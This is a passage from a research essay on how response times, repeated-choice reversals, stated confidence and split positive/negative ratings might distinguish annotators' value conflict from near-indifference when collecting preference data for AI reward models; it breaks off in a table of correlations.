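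This suggests that annotators, whose goal is to find the better reply, will answer quickly when both replies are good and slowly when both are bad. An annotator could then take much longer to choose between two insulting replies to the patient than between two excellent replies about eggs, although she is nearly indifferent in both cases. A slow answer might mean only that she disliked both replies.

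Evidence is limited from studies of human judgment that come closer to annotation. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people took an average of 8.84 seconds to rank one gamble above another, 9.73 to call two gambles equal and 10.49 to say they could not rank them, but none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. When people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, they were slower on pairs where their answers were unstable, and either near-indifference or value conflict could cause that instability. *ResponseRank* cites research in which people who responded slowly were sometimes thinking more about highly valued but conflicting options. It also cites a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In some settings, players who took longer cooperated more, so response time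 was related to which choice they made as well as to how hard it was.

Value conflict may slow people down on average, and the optimal-timing account gives a good reason why it might. But the direct evidence is too weak to justify inferring conflict from a slow answer, and a fast answer does not rule it out.

### Reward models that learn from time

Most of the machine-learning methods start from one identity. Record a choice of A as Y = 1 and a choice of B as Y = −1. The drift-diffusion model gives Y a mean of tanh(av), so dividing by the mean decision time cancels the tanh terms:

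mean of Y / mean decision time = v/a

The 2024 paper used this ratio to estimate a person's preferences by linear regression, as part of an algorithm that selects the next question to ask. In simulations based on three real datasets, the algorithm identified the best option more reliably than versions that used choices alone.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to data that developers have already collected and to reward models that are neural networks. Their difficulty was that a network must also predict the mean time for each pair, and mistakes in that prediction would distort the scores. They therefore designed a more robust loss. Let T be the observed time, t the predicted mean time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the score gap and r the gap to be learned. With a set to 1, the loss is the average of

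[Y − (T − t)r₀ − r·t]²

With the extra term (T − t)r₀, small errors in t affect the result only through their squares and their products with errors in r₀. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for linear reward models, the choice-only method's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their own method's error grows polynomially. They also tested their method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 preferences between AI-generated images, and it beat both choice-only training and a simpler loss that used response time.

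However, Sawarni and colleagues simulated both the choices and the response times in that test with the drift-diffusion model, using an existing image-scoring model as the true reward. The experiment therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model describes, but it can't show whether they do.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used response times to help a model adapt to new people. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few past ones without retraining. They proved that a simplified transformer given only choices can keep making errors about an unfamiliar person even with unlimited examples. In theory, adding response times removes this problem because the ratio of choice to time is a linear function of the person's preferences.

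In a simulation, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5% on people unlike those in the training data. Accuracy on people like those in the training data fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues then used real choices and response times from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get one item of the chosen pair at random. With 16 examples from each new group, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. This is evidence that response times contain information about preferences, at least for quick choices between snacks.

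None of this helps with an even split, because the mean of Y is then zero. The ratio is therefore zero whatever the response time, and methods based on it assign the same gap to all four cases in the table above. For a share near 50%, using time can make the estimate worse. Suppose an annotator picks the blunt reply 60% of the time. With a = 1, her mean time is 0.99, and the ratio gives a gap of 0.20, which equals her drift. If the subject makes her twice as cautious (a = 2) and she still picks the blunt reply 60% of the time, her mean time is 3.95 and her drift is 0.10, but the ratio gives a gap of only 0.05. The ratio in effect divides drift by caution, which does no harm when everyone is equally cautious on every pair but shrinks the scores of conflicted pairs if conflict makes people more careful.

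Echenique and colleagues study a related problem, disagreement between people. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of −2. With a = 1, A gets 52% of the choices, although the average drift, −0.25, favours B. The researchers showed that the average drift can be recovered from response times, even when each anonymous person answers only once. Their method gives more weight to fast choices, so the minority's strong preference counts for more.

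One test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and $10 later. The benchmark was the average of preferences fitted separately to each person. Estimates that used response times had a similarity to this average of about 0.998, where 1 means a perfect match in direction, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for estimates from choices alone. The improvement was consistent but small, because the choice-only estimates were already close.

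However, the method estimates only average drift. If an annotator has a drift of +2 on half of the occasions and −2 on the other half, her average is zero, the same as for someone who doesn't care. Their response times would still differ if everyone has the same boundary, as Echenique and colleagues assume. A mean time of 0.48 instead of 1.00 at an even split would then reveal strong, opposite drifts, though the method wasn't designed to look for them.

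The assumption of a shared boundary is also the weakest one for this purpose. Echenique and colleagues proved that if caution varies, their estimate of the boundary approaches the lowest one in the population. They suggest estimating the boundary separately for groups that developers can observe, such as different tasks or interfaces. This can't solve the problem if value conflict changes caution, because developers would first have to know which annotators were torn.

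### A test on real annotation times

*ResponseRank* avoids the ratio and uses only the order of response times. The method groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model so that faster choices tend to have larger score gaps. If s is the predicted gap between the chosen and rejected replies, the probability that a given comparison comes first in its group is

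exp(s) / (sum of exp(s) over the group)

The method removes the first comparison, applies the same formula to the rest, and repeats the process. An artificial item with a gap of zero always comes last, which pushes each chosen reply's score above that of the rejected reply. For a group with only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

In simulations, *ResponseRank* matched the accuracy of choice-only training while using 61% to 83% as much data. The researchers then tried it on MultiPref, which records how long annotators spent on each comparison of AI replies. They trained reward models with several signals of preference strength and scored them on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

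| Signal of preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |

Adding real response times from MultiPref to the choices worked no better than adding random numbers, and both made the reward model worse than using choices alone. This is the most relevant result for annotation, since the other methods relied on simulated times or on choices about food and money. It doesn't prove that response time is useless, because the recorded times also cover rating separate qualities and writing justifications.

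Even a positive result would not have shown whether response time separates near-indifference from value conflict. The researchers tested whether annotators agreed more on faster comparisons, using agreement as a stand-in for preference strength. But annotators may disagree about the dying patient because they are torn and about the eggs because they don't care, and a measure that tracks agreement would treat the two pairs alike.

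*ResponseRank* acknowledges that slow answers can come from conflicting options, but its method doesn't model this. The method relies on stronger preferences having shorter response times within each group, and its theory assumes that all differences in value lie on one common scale. The other four papers also use a single drift for each choice. None of the five has a separate term for the amount of evidence on both sides, so a slower answer means a weaker preference once the choice and the annotator's caution are fixed. If an annotator picks the blunt reply after a long struggle, *ResponseRank* pushes the blunt reply's score towards the comforting reply's, as though she had barely seen a difference.

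### Reading, interruptions and practice

Annotators probably spend most of the recorded time reading rather than deciding. Reading two 200-word replies at 240 words a minute takes 100 seconds. Someone who reads a tenth more slowly needs about 11 seconds more, which is several times the difference in response time between strictly ranked and unrankable gambles in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment.

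In MultiPref, a typical annotator's response times had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts but only −0.08 with agreement between annotators. Among texts of similar length, the second correlation weakened to −0.05. Longer texts also tended to have slightly less agreement, so length accounted for part of the apparent link between response time and preferences.

The two running examples differ in reading time even if all four replies are equally long. An annotator who has read one reply about eggs can skim the other because it is nearly the same, but she has to read both replies to the patient in full. The patient's pair could therefore take longer without any more deliberation, and a developer might mistake the extra time for evidence of conflict.

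Models usually include reading time as a fixed delay before the decision starts. Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks the delay may depend on the text. Echenique and colleagues give a correction for an unknown delay that is the same for everyone, but a delay that varies is much harder to correct for when each person answers only once. Showing the two buttons only after the annotator has finished reading doesn't fully solve the problem, since she may already have decided by then.

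Several other influences need attention:

- **Interruptions.** A phone call can add ten minutes to one answer. Medians, ranks and upper limits on recorded times reduce the damage, but an upper limit may also cut off genuine deliberation.
- **Practice.** People speed up as they work. *Dissociable roles of cortical excitation-inhibition balance* found faster responses as the number of completed trials grew. If all the medical questions came last, they would look easier than they are.
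- **Fatigue and pay.** Tired or bored annotators may slow down or start clicking at random, and payment per comparison rewards haste.
- **Order.** In *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know*, people favoured the first item they saw, and this bias was stronger in fast choices. Fast answers can therefore reflect position as well as preference.
- **Deliberate timing.** People can speed up or slow down to influence what an observer thinks of them. Annotators who learn that developers discount slow answers have a reason to answer faster.

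A fair test would compare value conflicts with a different kind of near-indifferent pair, such as two equally good explanations of how to boil an egg, written in completely different words. These would take about as much reading as two replies to the patient. Developers should match the pairs on length and difficulty of language, select pairs on which each annotator splits about evenly, and mix them in random order. They should also collect several answers per pair from each annotator, far enough apart that she doesn't just remember her last answer.

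If annotators then took longer over the conflicts, that would be evidence that conflict makes them more cautious. If they were faster and still switched between the replies, a change in the dominant value would be the more likely explanation. Equal mean times would not show which explanation is right, because the two effects may have cancelled out. Developers would then have to compare the spread of the times or use another measure.

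## Choice reversals on repeated questions

An annotator who chooses a blunt reply to a dying patient on Monday may choose a comforting one on Thursday. Developers who ask each question only once can't see these reversals. But even when they repeat questions, they can't tell from a high reversal rate whether the annotator is torn between the replies or hardly cares which is chosen.

Suppose she picks reply A with probability p on each occasion, and her answers on different occasions are independent. Two of her answers then differ with probability

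P(reversal) = 2p(1 − p)

This gives a reversal rate of 50% when p is 50%, 32% when p is 80%, and 9.5% when p is 95%. An annotator with no lean will therefore reverse half the time on both the egg replies and the replies to the patient. On these assumptions the reversal rate depends only on her choice share, so it can't separate two states with the same share. The timing of her reversals and what prompts them might separate the two.

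### Ten sessions of kidney choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' sides and shuffled the list of features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed only participants who gave at least 300 of the 600 requested answers, which left 19 of 30 recruits in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two.

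Stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who chose the same patient in eight of ten sessions is 80% stable. Study Two showed each repeated pair twice per session, so a person could give up to 20 answers per pair. Someone choosing at random would average about 59% stability over 20 answers, because one patient usually gets more than half the choices by chance.

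| Pair in Study Two | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability | Mean seconds, usual choice | Mean seconds, other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% | – | – |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| Controversial pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| Controversial pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 | 12.4 |

In controversial pair 2, one patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain twenty years and could work twice as many hours, but had no dependents and had waited only three years. The pooled choices split almost evenly, yet the average participant chose the patient they usually favored 86% of the time. Most of the split therefore came from disagreement between people. Only eight or nine people per controversial pair chose their usual patient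 less than 70% of the time, so few people in the study were close to evenly split themselves.

In Study One, only one of the three pairs meant to be controversial divided people enough to qualify, and its average stability was 89.7%.

Haste does not seem to explain the reversals. In Study Two, stability was 93.1% across all answers to repeated pairs and 92.1% among those that took at least nine seconds. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the reversals either. In one uncontroversial pair, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs, yet answers were 99% stable.

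The slower answers in the last column are harder to interpret because they pool different people, and those who found a pair difficult may have been both slower and less stable. Comparing each person's own answers would be more informative. In the simple drift-diffusion model, someone with a fixed drift takes equally long on average to reach either boundary, so if her unusual answers were also slower, her drift probably changed between occasions.

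### Small gaps between large reasons

Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people reverse more often when a decision is close. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers, giving each patient a priority score that was a weighted sum of the patient's features. On the controversial pairs, stability rose with the gap between the two patients' scores (Spearman rank correlation of 0.54).

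The correlation may be somewhat inflated. Repeated pairs made up 12 of the 60 questions in each session of Study Two, so the researchers fitted the weights partly to the same answers they then used the scores to explain.

Even a perfect correlation would not separate indifference from value conflict, because the score gap, like κ in Flanigan and Si's framework, leaves out the total evidence, r. Two patients can have similar scores even though one has a much better prognosis and the other has waited much longer. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who reverses on a close pair may be indifferent, but add that the patients themselves won't be indifferent to the choice.

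A reanalysis could include the missing total, calculated for each participant and pair by multiplying each feature difference by the participant's fitted weight for that feature and summing the absolute values. It could then test whether stability falls as this total grows among pairs with the same score gap.

Suppose people's weights drift, each varying between occasions with a standard deviation of 20%, and other noise adds a standard deviation of 0.5 to the gap. If the features favouring the two patients contribute x and y on average, the gap has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.2²(x² + y²)).

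| Contributions | Average gap | Total | Chance of choosing the favoured patient | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 and −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 83% | 28% |
| +3.0 and −2.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 71% | 42% |

If real participants show this pattern, more reversals than the score gap predicts would suggest value conflict. If the total makes no difference, reversals only show that a pair is close.

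The researchers would need to fit the weights to the pairs that did not repeat, to avoid circularity. They would also have little variation to study, because the patients in all three controversial pairs differed on all five features. A new study could use each person's first-session answers to build pairs with equal score gaps for that person, some with similar patients and some with very different ones.

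The timing of reversals offers another test. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In Study Two, models from different sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Models trained on the choices of a rule that never made a mistake agreed on 88.6%. The researchers took the lower agreement within a person as evidence that people change how they decide, but occasionally clicking the wrong patient would also lower agreement, even if a person's weights stayed fixed.

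Participants in Study Two saw each repeated pair twice per session, which allows a better check. If a person's weights drift from day to day, two answers from the same session should agree more often than answers from different sessions. Independent slips should cause reversals equally often within and between sessions. People may also remember what they answered half an hour earlier, so the comparison needs some near-indifferent pairs to measure how much agreement memory produces.

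### Ambivalent and uncertain opinions

Psychologists have studied a similar question with opinions, and they call someone ambivalent if she has strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) uses a telephone survey that asked registered Florida voters in early 1999 and again that June whether they were pro-choice or pro-life. People could also answer "neutral" or "don't know". Of the 418 who answered both times, 104 (25%) changed their answer, and 41 of those switched between pro-choice and pro-life.

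In the first interview, voters also rated how much they had "mixed feelings and beliefs" and whether they thought their views were "absolutely correct". Among people with the highest certainty, each extra point on the five-point "mixed" scale raised the odds of changing their answers by about 54%. Among less certain people, it had no clear effect. Each extra point of certainty lowered the odds of changing by about 31%, but only among people whose views were not very mixed.

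A confident answer can still be unstable if the person sees merit on both sides. Luttrell and colleagues attribute this to which reasons come to mind. A news report or a conversation can remind someone of one side's reasons, and if she trusts her own judgment, she will answer accordingly until something else reminds her of the other side's.

The survey also asked whether people felt "torn". Those who did changed their choices more often, and how certain they were made no difference to that effect. This fits the idea that people can have strong reasons on both sides without finding it unpleasant, so an annotator who doesn't look distressed may still have a value conflict.

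The survey interviewed each person only twice, so it can't distinguish people who settled on a new view from people who would have switched back. It also didn't identify voters who hardly cared about abortion, so it did not compare value conflict with near-indifference.

### Testing with cues

If conflicted annotators answer based on whichever consideration comes to mind, an experimenter can try to influence their answers. Before some comparisons, annotators could judge an unrelated case about a doctor who hid a mistake, which should make them think more about honesty. Before others, they could judge a case about a cruel remark, which should make them think more about kindness. If their choices on a pair reverse in line with these cues, they probably have strong reasons on both sides.

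Suppose the honesty cue raises the weight on honesty from 1 to 1.2 and lowers the weight on kindness from 1 to 0.8, and the kindness cue does the opposite. The blunt reply's advantage is then 3 × 1.2 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.2 after the honesty cue and −1.2 after the kindness cue. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose it 77% of the time after the honesty cue and 23% after the kindness cue. The same cues change the first egg reply's advantage to only 0.04 or −0.04, so annotators choose it 51% or 49% of the time.

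Near-indifferent choices should instead depend on trivial details, such as which reply is on the left. But an order effect alone doesn't identify them. If being on the left is worth 0.3 points, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the left-hand reply gets 57% of the choices in both pairs. If annotators' weights drift, position matters less for the patient's pair, for the same reason that a small bonus does. The strongest sign of near-indifference is that answers change with position but not with the value cues.

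A cue that is too direct would spoil the test. An annotator told to think about honesty may choose the slightly more candid egg reply every time, because she now has a tiebreaker. Indirect cues reduce this risk. A control cue about a value that doesn't distinguish the replies, such as brevity when both are equally long, can show whether annotators are just doing what they think the experimenter wants. The cue also mustn't contain facts about the patient, since learning that he asked for a frank answer could reasonably change anyone's choice.

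### Testing with more information

The political scientists R. Michael Alvarez and John Brehm developed a way to study unstable answers with surveys that ask each person only once. They reason that people who lack information should become more predictable as they learn more, while ambivalent people should not. More information may even make ambivalent people less predictable, by giving them more reasons on both sides. *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (Alvarez and Brehm, 1997) makes the weaker claim that ambivalence in their sense "cannot be altered with additional information".

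Their model estimates which way people lean and how widely their answers spread around that lean. Keele and Park (2006), in *Difficult Choices*, give it as

P(yes) = Φ(xβ / exp(zγ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a score into a probability. The variables in x, such as religion, shift the answer in one direction. The variables in z, such as information or value conflict, widen or narrow the spread. A wider spread brings the probability closer to 50%.

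In a 1995 application of the method to seven questions about abortion, value conflict significantly widened the spread of answers on five. But Alvarez and Brehm (1997) attributed the variability in attitudes to racial policy to uncertainty rather than ambivalence. In *Speaking in 2 Voices* (1998), they studied attitudes to the US tax service and found a further source of variability, which they called equivocation. It arose when people expected the service to be both responsive and honest. General knowledge made answers only modestly more predictable, and knowledge about the tax service itself did not make them more predictable.

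These findings are less secure than they look, because yes-or-no answers don't allow separate estimates of lean and spread. Halving a person's lean has the same effect on the formula as doubling their spread. Keele and Park point out that the model is equivalent to one with a constant spread, where the variables affect the lean in a more complicated way. A result that seems to show ambivalence could therefore mean that religion, for example, matters less to some people's answers than to others'.

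The estimates are also unreliable. Keele and Park simulated data that fitted the model perfectly, with 1,000 people per sample, and the reported 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time. Replacing one variable that affects the lean with a close substitute, correlated at 0.9 with the original, made every estimate at least 60% too small. When they recalculated the standard errors in the 1995 study by repeatedly resampling its data, value conflict had a significant effect on three of the seven questions instead of five.

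Researchers also disagree about how uncertainty affects the spread of people's answers. Alvarez and Franklin, in *Attitudes, Uncertainty and Survey Responses*, predict that uncertain people's answers will vary less, because they tend to choose the middle of a scale. Uncertainty may therefore widen or narrow the spread depending on whether the scale has a midpoint.

Forced choices can't show which of two evenly split pairs has the larger spread, because with no lean the formula gives Φ(0) = 50% whatever the spread. Graded answers could help. In the earlier worked example, the annotator's drifting weights moved the blunt reply's advantage between −3 and 3 and the first egg reply's between −0.1 and 0.1. On a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", her answers would vary widely on the first pair and stay near the middle on the second.

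If she then learned more about what each reply offered the patient, and both differences grew by half, the first range would widen to between −4.5 and 4.5, but her forced choices would still split evenly. A narrow spread doesn't rule out conflict, though, because someone who is torn every time may still give mild answers.

### Repeat checks on annotators

Some developers use repeated questions to check annotators' work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes giving annotators some comparisons twice and linking their pay to how often their two answers match. It finds that this often works better than comparing their answers with an expert's, especially when preferences are close to evenly split. An expert may reasonably disagree with an annotator on such pairs, but differences between people don't affect whether an annotator's own two answers match.

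The method assumes that committed annotators rarely change their answers when a question is repeated. That is reasonable if the even split comes from people with firm, opposite views, as it mostly did on the kidney pairs. But an attentive annotator who is torn or indifferent would reverse her choice on half of the repeats, just like someone who clicks at random. If her pay depended on matching her earlier answers, she could always choose the longer reply, which would make her answers more consistent but less useful. Quality checks should therefore use pairs with a clear answer.

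Annotators can be highly consistent on repeated questions in other annotation tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of language-model replies on form, on meaning and overall, then rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Because these averages cover all repeated pairs, ratings could still have changed a lot on a few difficult ones. The annotators were also giving ratings rather than choosing a winner.

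One person's changes can also have a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one reader's annotations of the same myths, made months apart. The reader divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The labels followed much the same sequence but started one step apart, so the changes weren't random. Language models didn't show this shift, and Shvets suggests that supposedly human annotations with unusually stable labels may have come from a model. One reader is too few to set a threshold, but the study is a good reason to keep every repeated answer, not just the agreement rate.

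### A practical design

A study of annotators could use 12 conflict pairs, 12 near-indifferent pairs and six pairs with a clear answer. As in the response-time test, the replies in each near-indifferent pair should use completely different words. At 100 seconds per comparison, a session would last about 50 minutes. Six sessions, three or four days apart, would take under three weeks.

| Session | Value cue | Reply on the left |
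|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | Honesty | A |
| 3 | Kindness | B |
| 4 | Honesty | B |
| 5 | Kindness | A |
| 6 | None | A |

Different annotators should get the four cued sessions in different orders, so that practice and real changes of mind don't consistently coincide with one cue. The uncued sessions give the ordinary reversal rate. They also help identify people who have settled on a new view, such as someone who always picks the blunt reply up to the third session and the comforting one after that.

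With 40 annotators, each pair would get 80 answers under each value cue. The random error in the difference between the two cues would be about eight percentage points, so a swing of 20 points between them should be detectable. In the invented example, the predicted swings were 54 points for the patient's pair and two for the eggs. Researchers should calculate each person's swing before averaging.

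After the sixth session, annotators could judge the pairs again with additional facts. The expected results are:

| Cause of the reversals | Value cues | Swapping sides | Additional facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | Little effect | Answers may follow position | Little effect |
| Value conflict | Answers follow the cue | Usually a smaller effect than the cue | Reversals continue |
| Missing information | Little effect | Answers may follow position | Reversals mostly stop |
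| Inattention | Little effect | Answers may follow position | Little effect |

The clear pairs are needed to tell near-indifference from inattention, because an inattentive annotator will reverse on the clear pairs too. Like the small-improvement test, the design may miss a conflicted annotator who is certain that honesty and kindness count equally.

Memory is a greater problem here than in the kidney study. People are more likely to remember a conversation with a dying patient than a list of ages and waiting times, and they may repeat their first answer to be consistent. That would make conflict pairs look more stable than near-indifferent ones. Using several patients and putting other questions between the repeats would help, and annotators could say at the end which pairs they recognised. Longer gaps between repeats would also help people forget their first answers, but would allow more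 real changes of mind.

More sessions would give better estimates for each person, but more people would drop out. In the kidney studies, which asked for ten sessions, only 57% of recruits in Study One and 35% in Study Two gave all 600 answers.

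## Stated confidence and separate ratings of each side

Developers could ask annotators after each comparison how sure they are that they picked the better reply. This takes a few seconds, whereas studying reversals takes weeks. But low confidence could mean either that an annotator hardly cares which reply wins or that she is torn between them. Psychologists who study attitudes met a similar problem in the 1970s and partly solved it by asking for two ratings instead of one.

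### What a confidence question leaves out

Lee and Daunizeau (2021), in *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making*, define confidence as the probability that the chosen option is worth more to the person than the other one. People have only an uncertain sense of what each option is worth. If m is the average difference in value that a person expects and s is the standard deviation of her uncertainty about it, a normal curve gives

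confidence = Φ(|m|/s)

With equal weights on honesty and kindness, m is zero for both the egg replies and the replies to the dying patient. Confidence is then 50% for both pairs, however large s is. When m isn't zero, confidence depends only on the ratio of m to s. An annotator who expects a difference of 0.1, give or take 0.1, is 84% confident, and so is one who expects a difference of 3, give or take 3.

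Other questions could reveal more. An annotator could say how hard the choice was, how much worse the wrong reply would be, or whether she would regret losing what the rejected reply offered even if her choice was right. The definitions of the states suggest these answers:

| Question | Near-indifference | Value conflict, unsettled | Value conflict, settled | Unknown drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
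| How sure are you that you chose the better reply? | Not sure | Not sure | Sure | Not sure |
| How hard was the choice? | Easy, if she sees how little differs | Hard | Easy or hard | Hard |
| How much worse would the wrong reply be? | Hardly worse | Much worse | Much worse | Much worse |
| If you chose correctly, would you still regret losing what the other reply offered? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

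The question about harm separates near-indifference from the other three columns, but it needs careful wording. If developers ask how important the conversation is, an annotator will give a high rating even when the two replies to the dying patient are nearly identical and it hardly matters which one he gets. The regret question could separate value conflict from missing information, because the reply with the wrong dose contains nothing she would regret giving up. It is also the hardest to answer, since the annotator has to imagine regretting a choice she believes was correct.

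### What confidence tracks

In *Confidence in value-based choice* (2013), De Martino, Fleming and colleagues had 20 hungry people choose between pairs of snacks and rate their confidence in each choice. The participants later bid money for each snack, which showed how much they valued it. They were more confident when the two snacks differed more in value, but this difference explained only 17.7% of the variation in confidence.

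Each pair appeared twice, and people reversed 14.7% of their choices. They had been less confident in those choices the first time, with an average rating of 211, compared with 340 for choices they repeated. Confidence predicted reversals even after the researchers accounted for the difference in value. After the same adjustment, confidence the first time a pair appeared also correlated with confidence the second time for 19 of the 20 people, so some lasting feature of the pair seems to have affected confidence.

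That feature could have been a conflict between taste and health, but De Martino and colleagues did not measure the two separately. They explain confidence with a race model, in which evidence for each snack builds up until one total reaches a threshold. Confidence is the gap between the totals at that moment. Low confidence means the other snack's total was close behind, which can happen whether the choice matters a lot or hardly at all.

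Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, came closer to varying conflict while holding the value difference fixed. In their example, two pairs of options are scored on two equally important attributes. The options score (90, 30) and (20, 80) in the first pair, and (65, 55) and (45, 55) in the second. The averages are 60 and 50 in both pairs, but each option has a large advantage over the other only in the first pair. Lee and Holyoak call this disparity, and calculate it as the distance between two options after removing the difference in overall value, using each person's own attribute weights.

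In their main experiment, 50 people rated snacks for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition, then chose one snack from each of 50 pairs. The researchers estimated the effects of value difference and disparity together, in standardised units. Confidence rose by 0.313 with a larger value difference and by 0.071 with more disparity, so at the same value difference, people were slightly more confident when the attributes conflicted. A developer who took low confidence as a sign of conflict would have been wrong about these choices, though the effect of disparity is far too small to classify any single comparison.

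Lee and Holyoak expected this result because people revise their ratings to fit a choice. When participants rated the snacks again, the chosen ones had risen by an average of 2.8 points relative to the rejected ones on a 100-point scale. The gain was larger for pairs with more disparity. Someone who begins with strong reasons on both sides may therefore persuade herself to favor one side and end up fairly sure.

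Snacks are a mild test of value conflict, though, because few people agonise over nutrition. Lee and Hare (2023), in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, used the same pairs with 107 other people and found that pleasure contributed far more than nutrition to overall appeal (coefficients of 0.78 and 0.14). An annotator who cares deeply about both honesty and kindness may find it harder to persuade herself that either reply is better.

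Confidence also depends on things unrelated to conflict. Lee and Hare's participants were more confident when they were more certain how pleasant and nutritious the snacks were, and when both snacks were pleasant. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) likewise found that people were more confident when the options were more valuable and when they were more certain of the options' value. An annotator may therefore report low confidence because she can't tell how honest a reply is, or because she dislikes both replies.

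In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, the economists Enke and Graeber (2023) studied a related kind of doubt. They asked people how sure they were that their answers were the best ones for them, in tasks about lotteries, beliefs and economic forecasts. Less certain people gave answers that varied less with the probabilities they were given and stayed closer to an intermediate value. If annotators behave the same way, those who are unsure for any of the reasons above will give ratings closer to the middle of a graded scale. The tasks did not compare value conflict with near-indifference.

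### Asking people how torn they feel

Lee and Daunizeau asked 41 people to report how much they had thought about each choice between two foods and how sure they were of it. People reported more effort when they had rated the foods closer together (a standardised effect of −0.21 for the difference in ratings). Their certainty about the ratings had a much weaker effect (−0.05), and the study of choices among three options found no clear effect of certainty on effort. Reported effort therefore mostly reflects how close the options are, which is the same in the two running examples.

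There is some reason to expect annotators to put more effort into the case about the patient. In a few of Lee and Daunizeau's trials, people knew they would have to eat the food they chose. The results broadly fitted the prediction that people put more effort into these choices. But an annotator might take the same care over two almost identical replies if the topic is serious enough.

In *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019) asked people how conflicted they felt about dilemmas that involved killing one person to save others. The dilemmas varied in how strongly the circumstances favoured the killing. People felt less conflicted when the case for it was very weak or very strong, and when they gave an extreme answer.

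This shows that people can report conflict about moral questions sensibly. But their reports depended on how evenly the reasons balanced, as confidence does. Lives were at stake in every dilemma, so the study can't show whether people would have reported less conflict about an evenly balanced but trivial choice.

### Rating the good and the bad separately

Attitude researchers traditionally used a single scale from bad to good. In 1972, the psychologist Kalman Kaplan pointed out that the midpoint of this scale mixes people who see nothing good or bad in the thing they are rating with people who see a great deal of both. He proposed having people rate the good side while ignoring the bad, then the bad side while ignoring the good. Annotation scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better" have the same flaw at the midpoint.

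Let P be the positive rating and N the negative one. Researchers have proposed several ways of combining them into an index of ambivalence:

- **Kaplan:** (P + N) − |P − N|, which is twice the smaller rating.
- **Griffin:** (P + N)/2 − |P − N|, which rises with the average strength of the two sides and falls with the gap between them.
- **Gradual threshold model:** 5C^0.4 − D^(1/C), where C is the smaller rating and D the larger, on a scale where 1 means "none".

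Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, designed the third formula to fit how conflicted people say they feel. With no reactions on the smaller side, C is 1 and the formula becomes 5 − D, so predicted ambivalence falls as reactions on the larger side increase. As C grows, the exponent 1/C shrinks and the larger side soon stops affecting the result. Because C is raised to the power of 0.4, the first few conflicting reactions add the most.

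| Ratings (P, N), from 1 to 6 | Net rating | Kaplan | Griffin | Gradual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |
| (6, 6) | 0 | 12 | 6 | 8.9 |
| (4, 2) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4.6 |
| (6, 1) | 5 | 2 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

All three indices separate the first two rows, which a single scale cannot do, but none is a good measure of indifference. Kaplan's index gives the same score to someone who sees nothing good or bad and someone who sees only good. Griffin's gives the same score to ratings of (1, 1) and (4, 2). Developers who want to know which state a person is in should therefore keep both ratings.

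Researchers have tested the indices by comparing them with direct reports of feeling mixed or conflicted. In Priester and Petty's first experiment, 323 students rated topics such as legalised abortion, a brand of hamburger and their own mothers. They answered the direct questions about half an hour before or after giving the separate ratings. In two further experiments, 151 students read lists of good and bad traits describing fictitious people, and the researchers calculated the indices from the number of each. In *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, Riketta (2000) had 100 students rate a fictitious person described by four traits.

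| Correlation with felt conflict | Kaplan | Griffin | Gradual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priester and Petty, real topics | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
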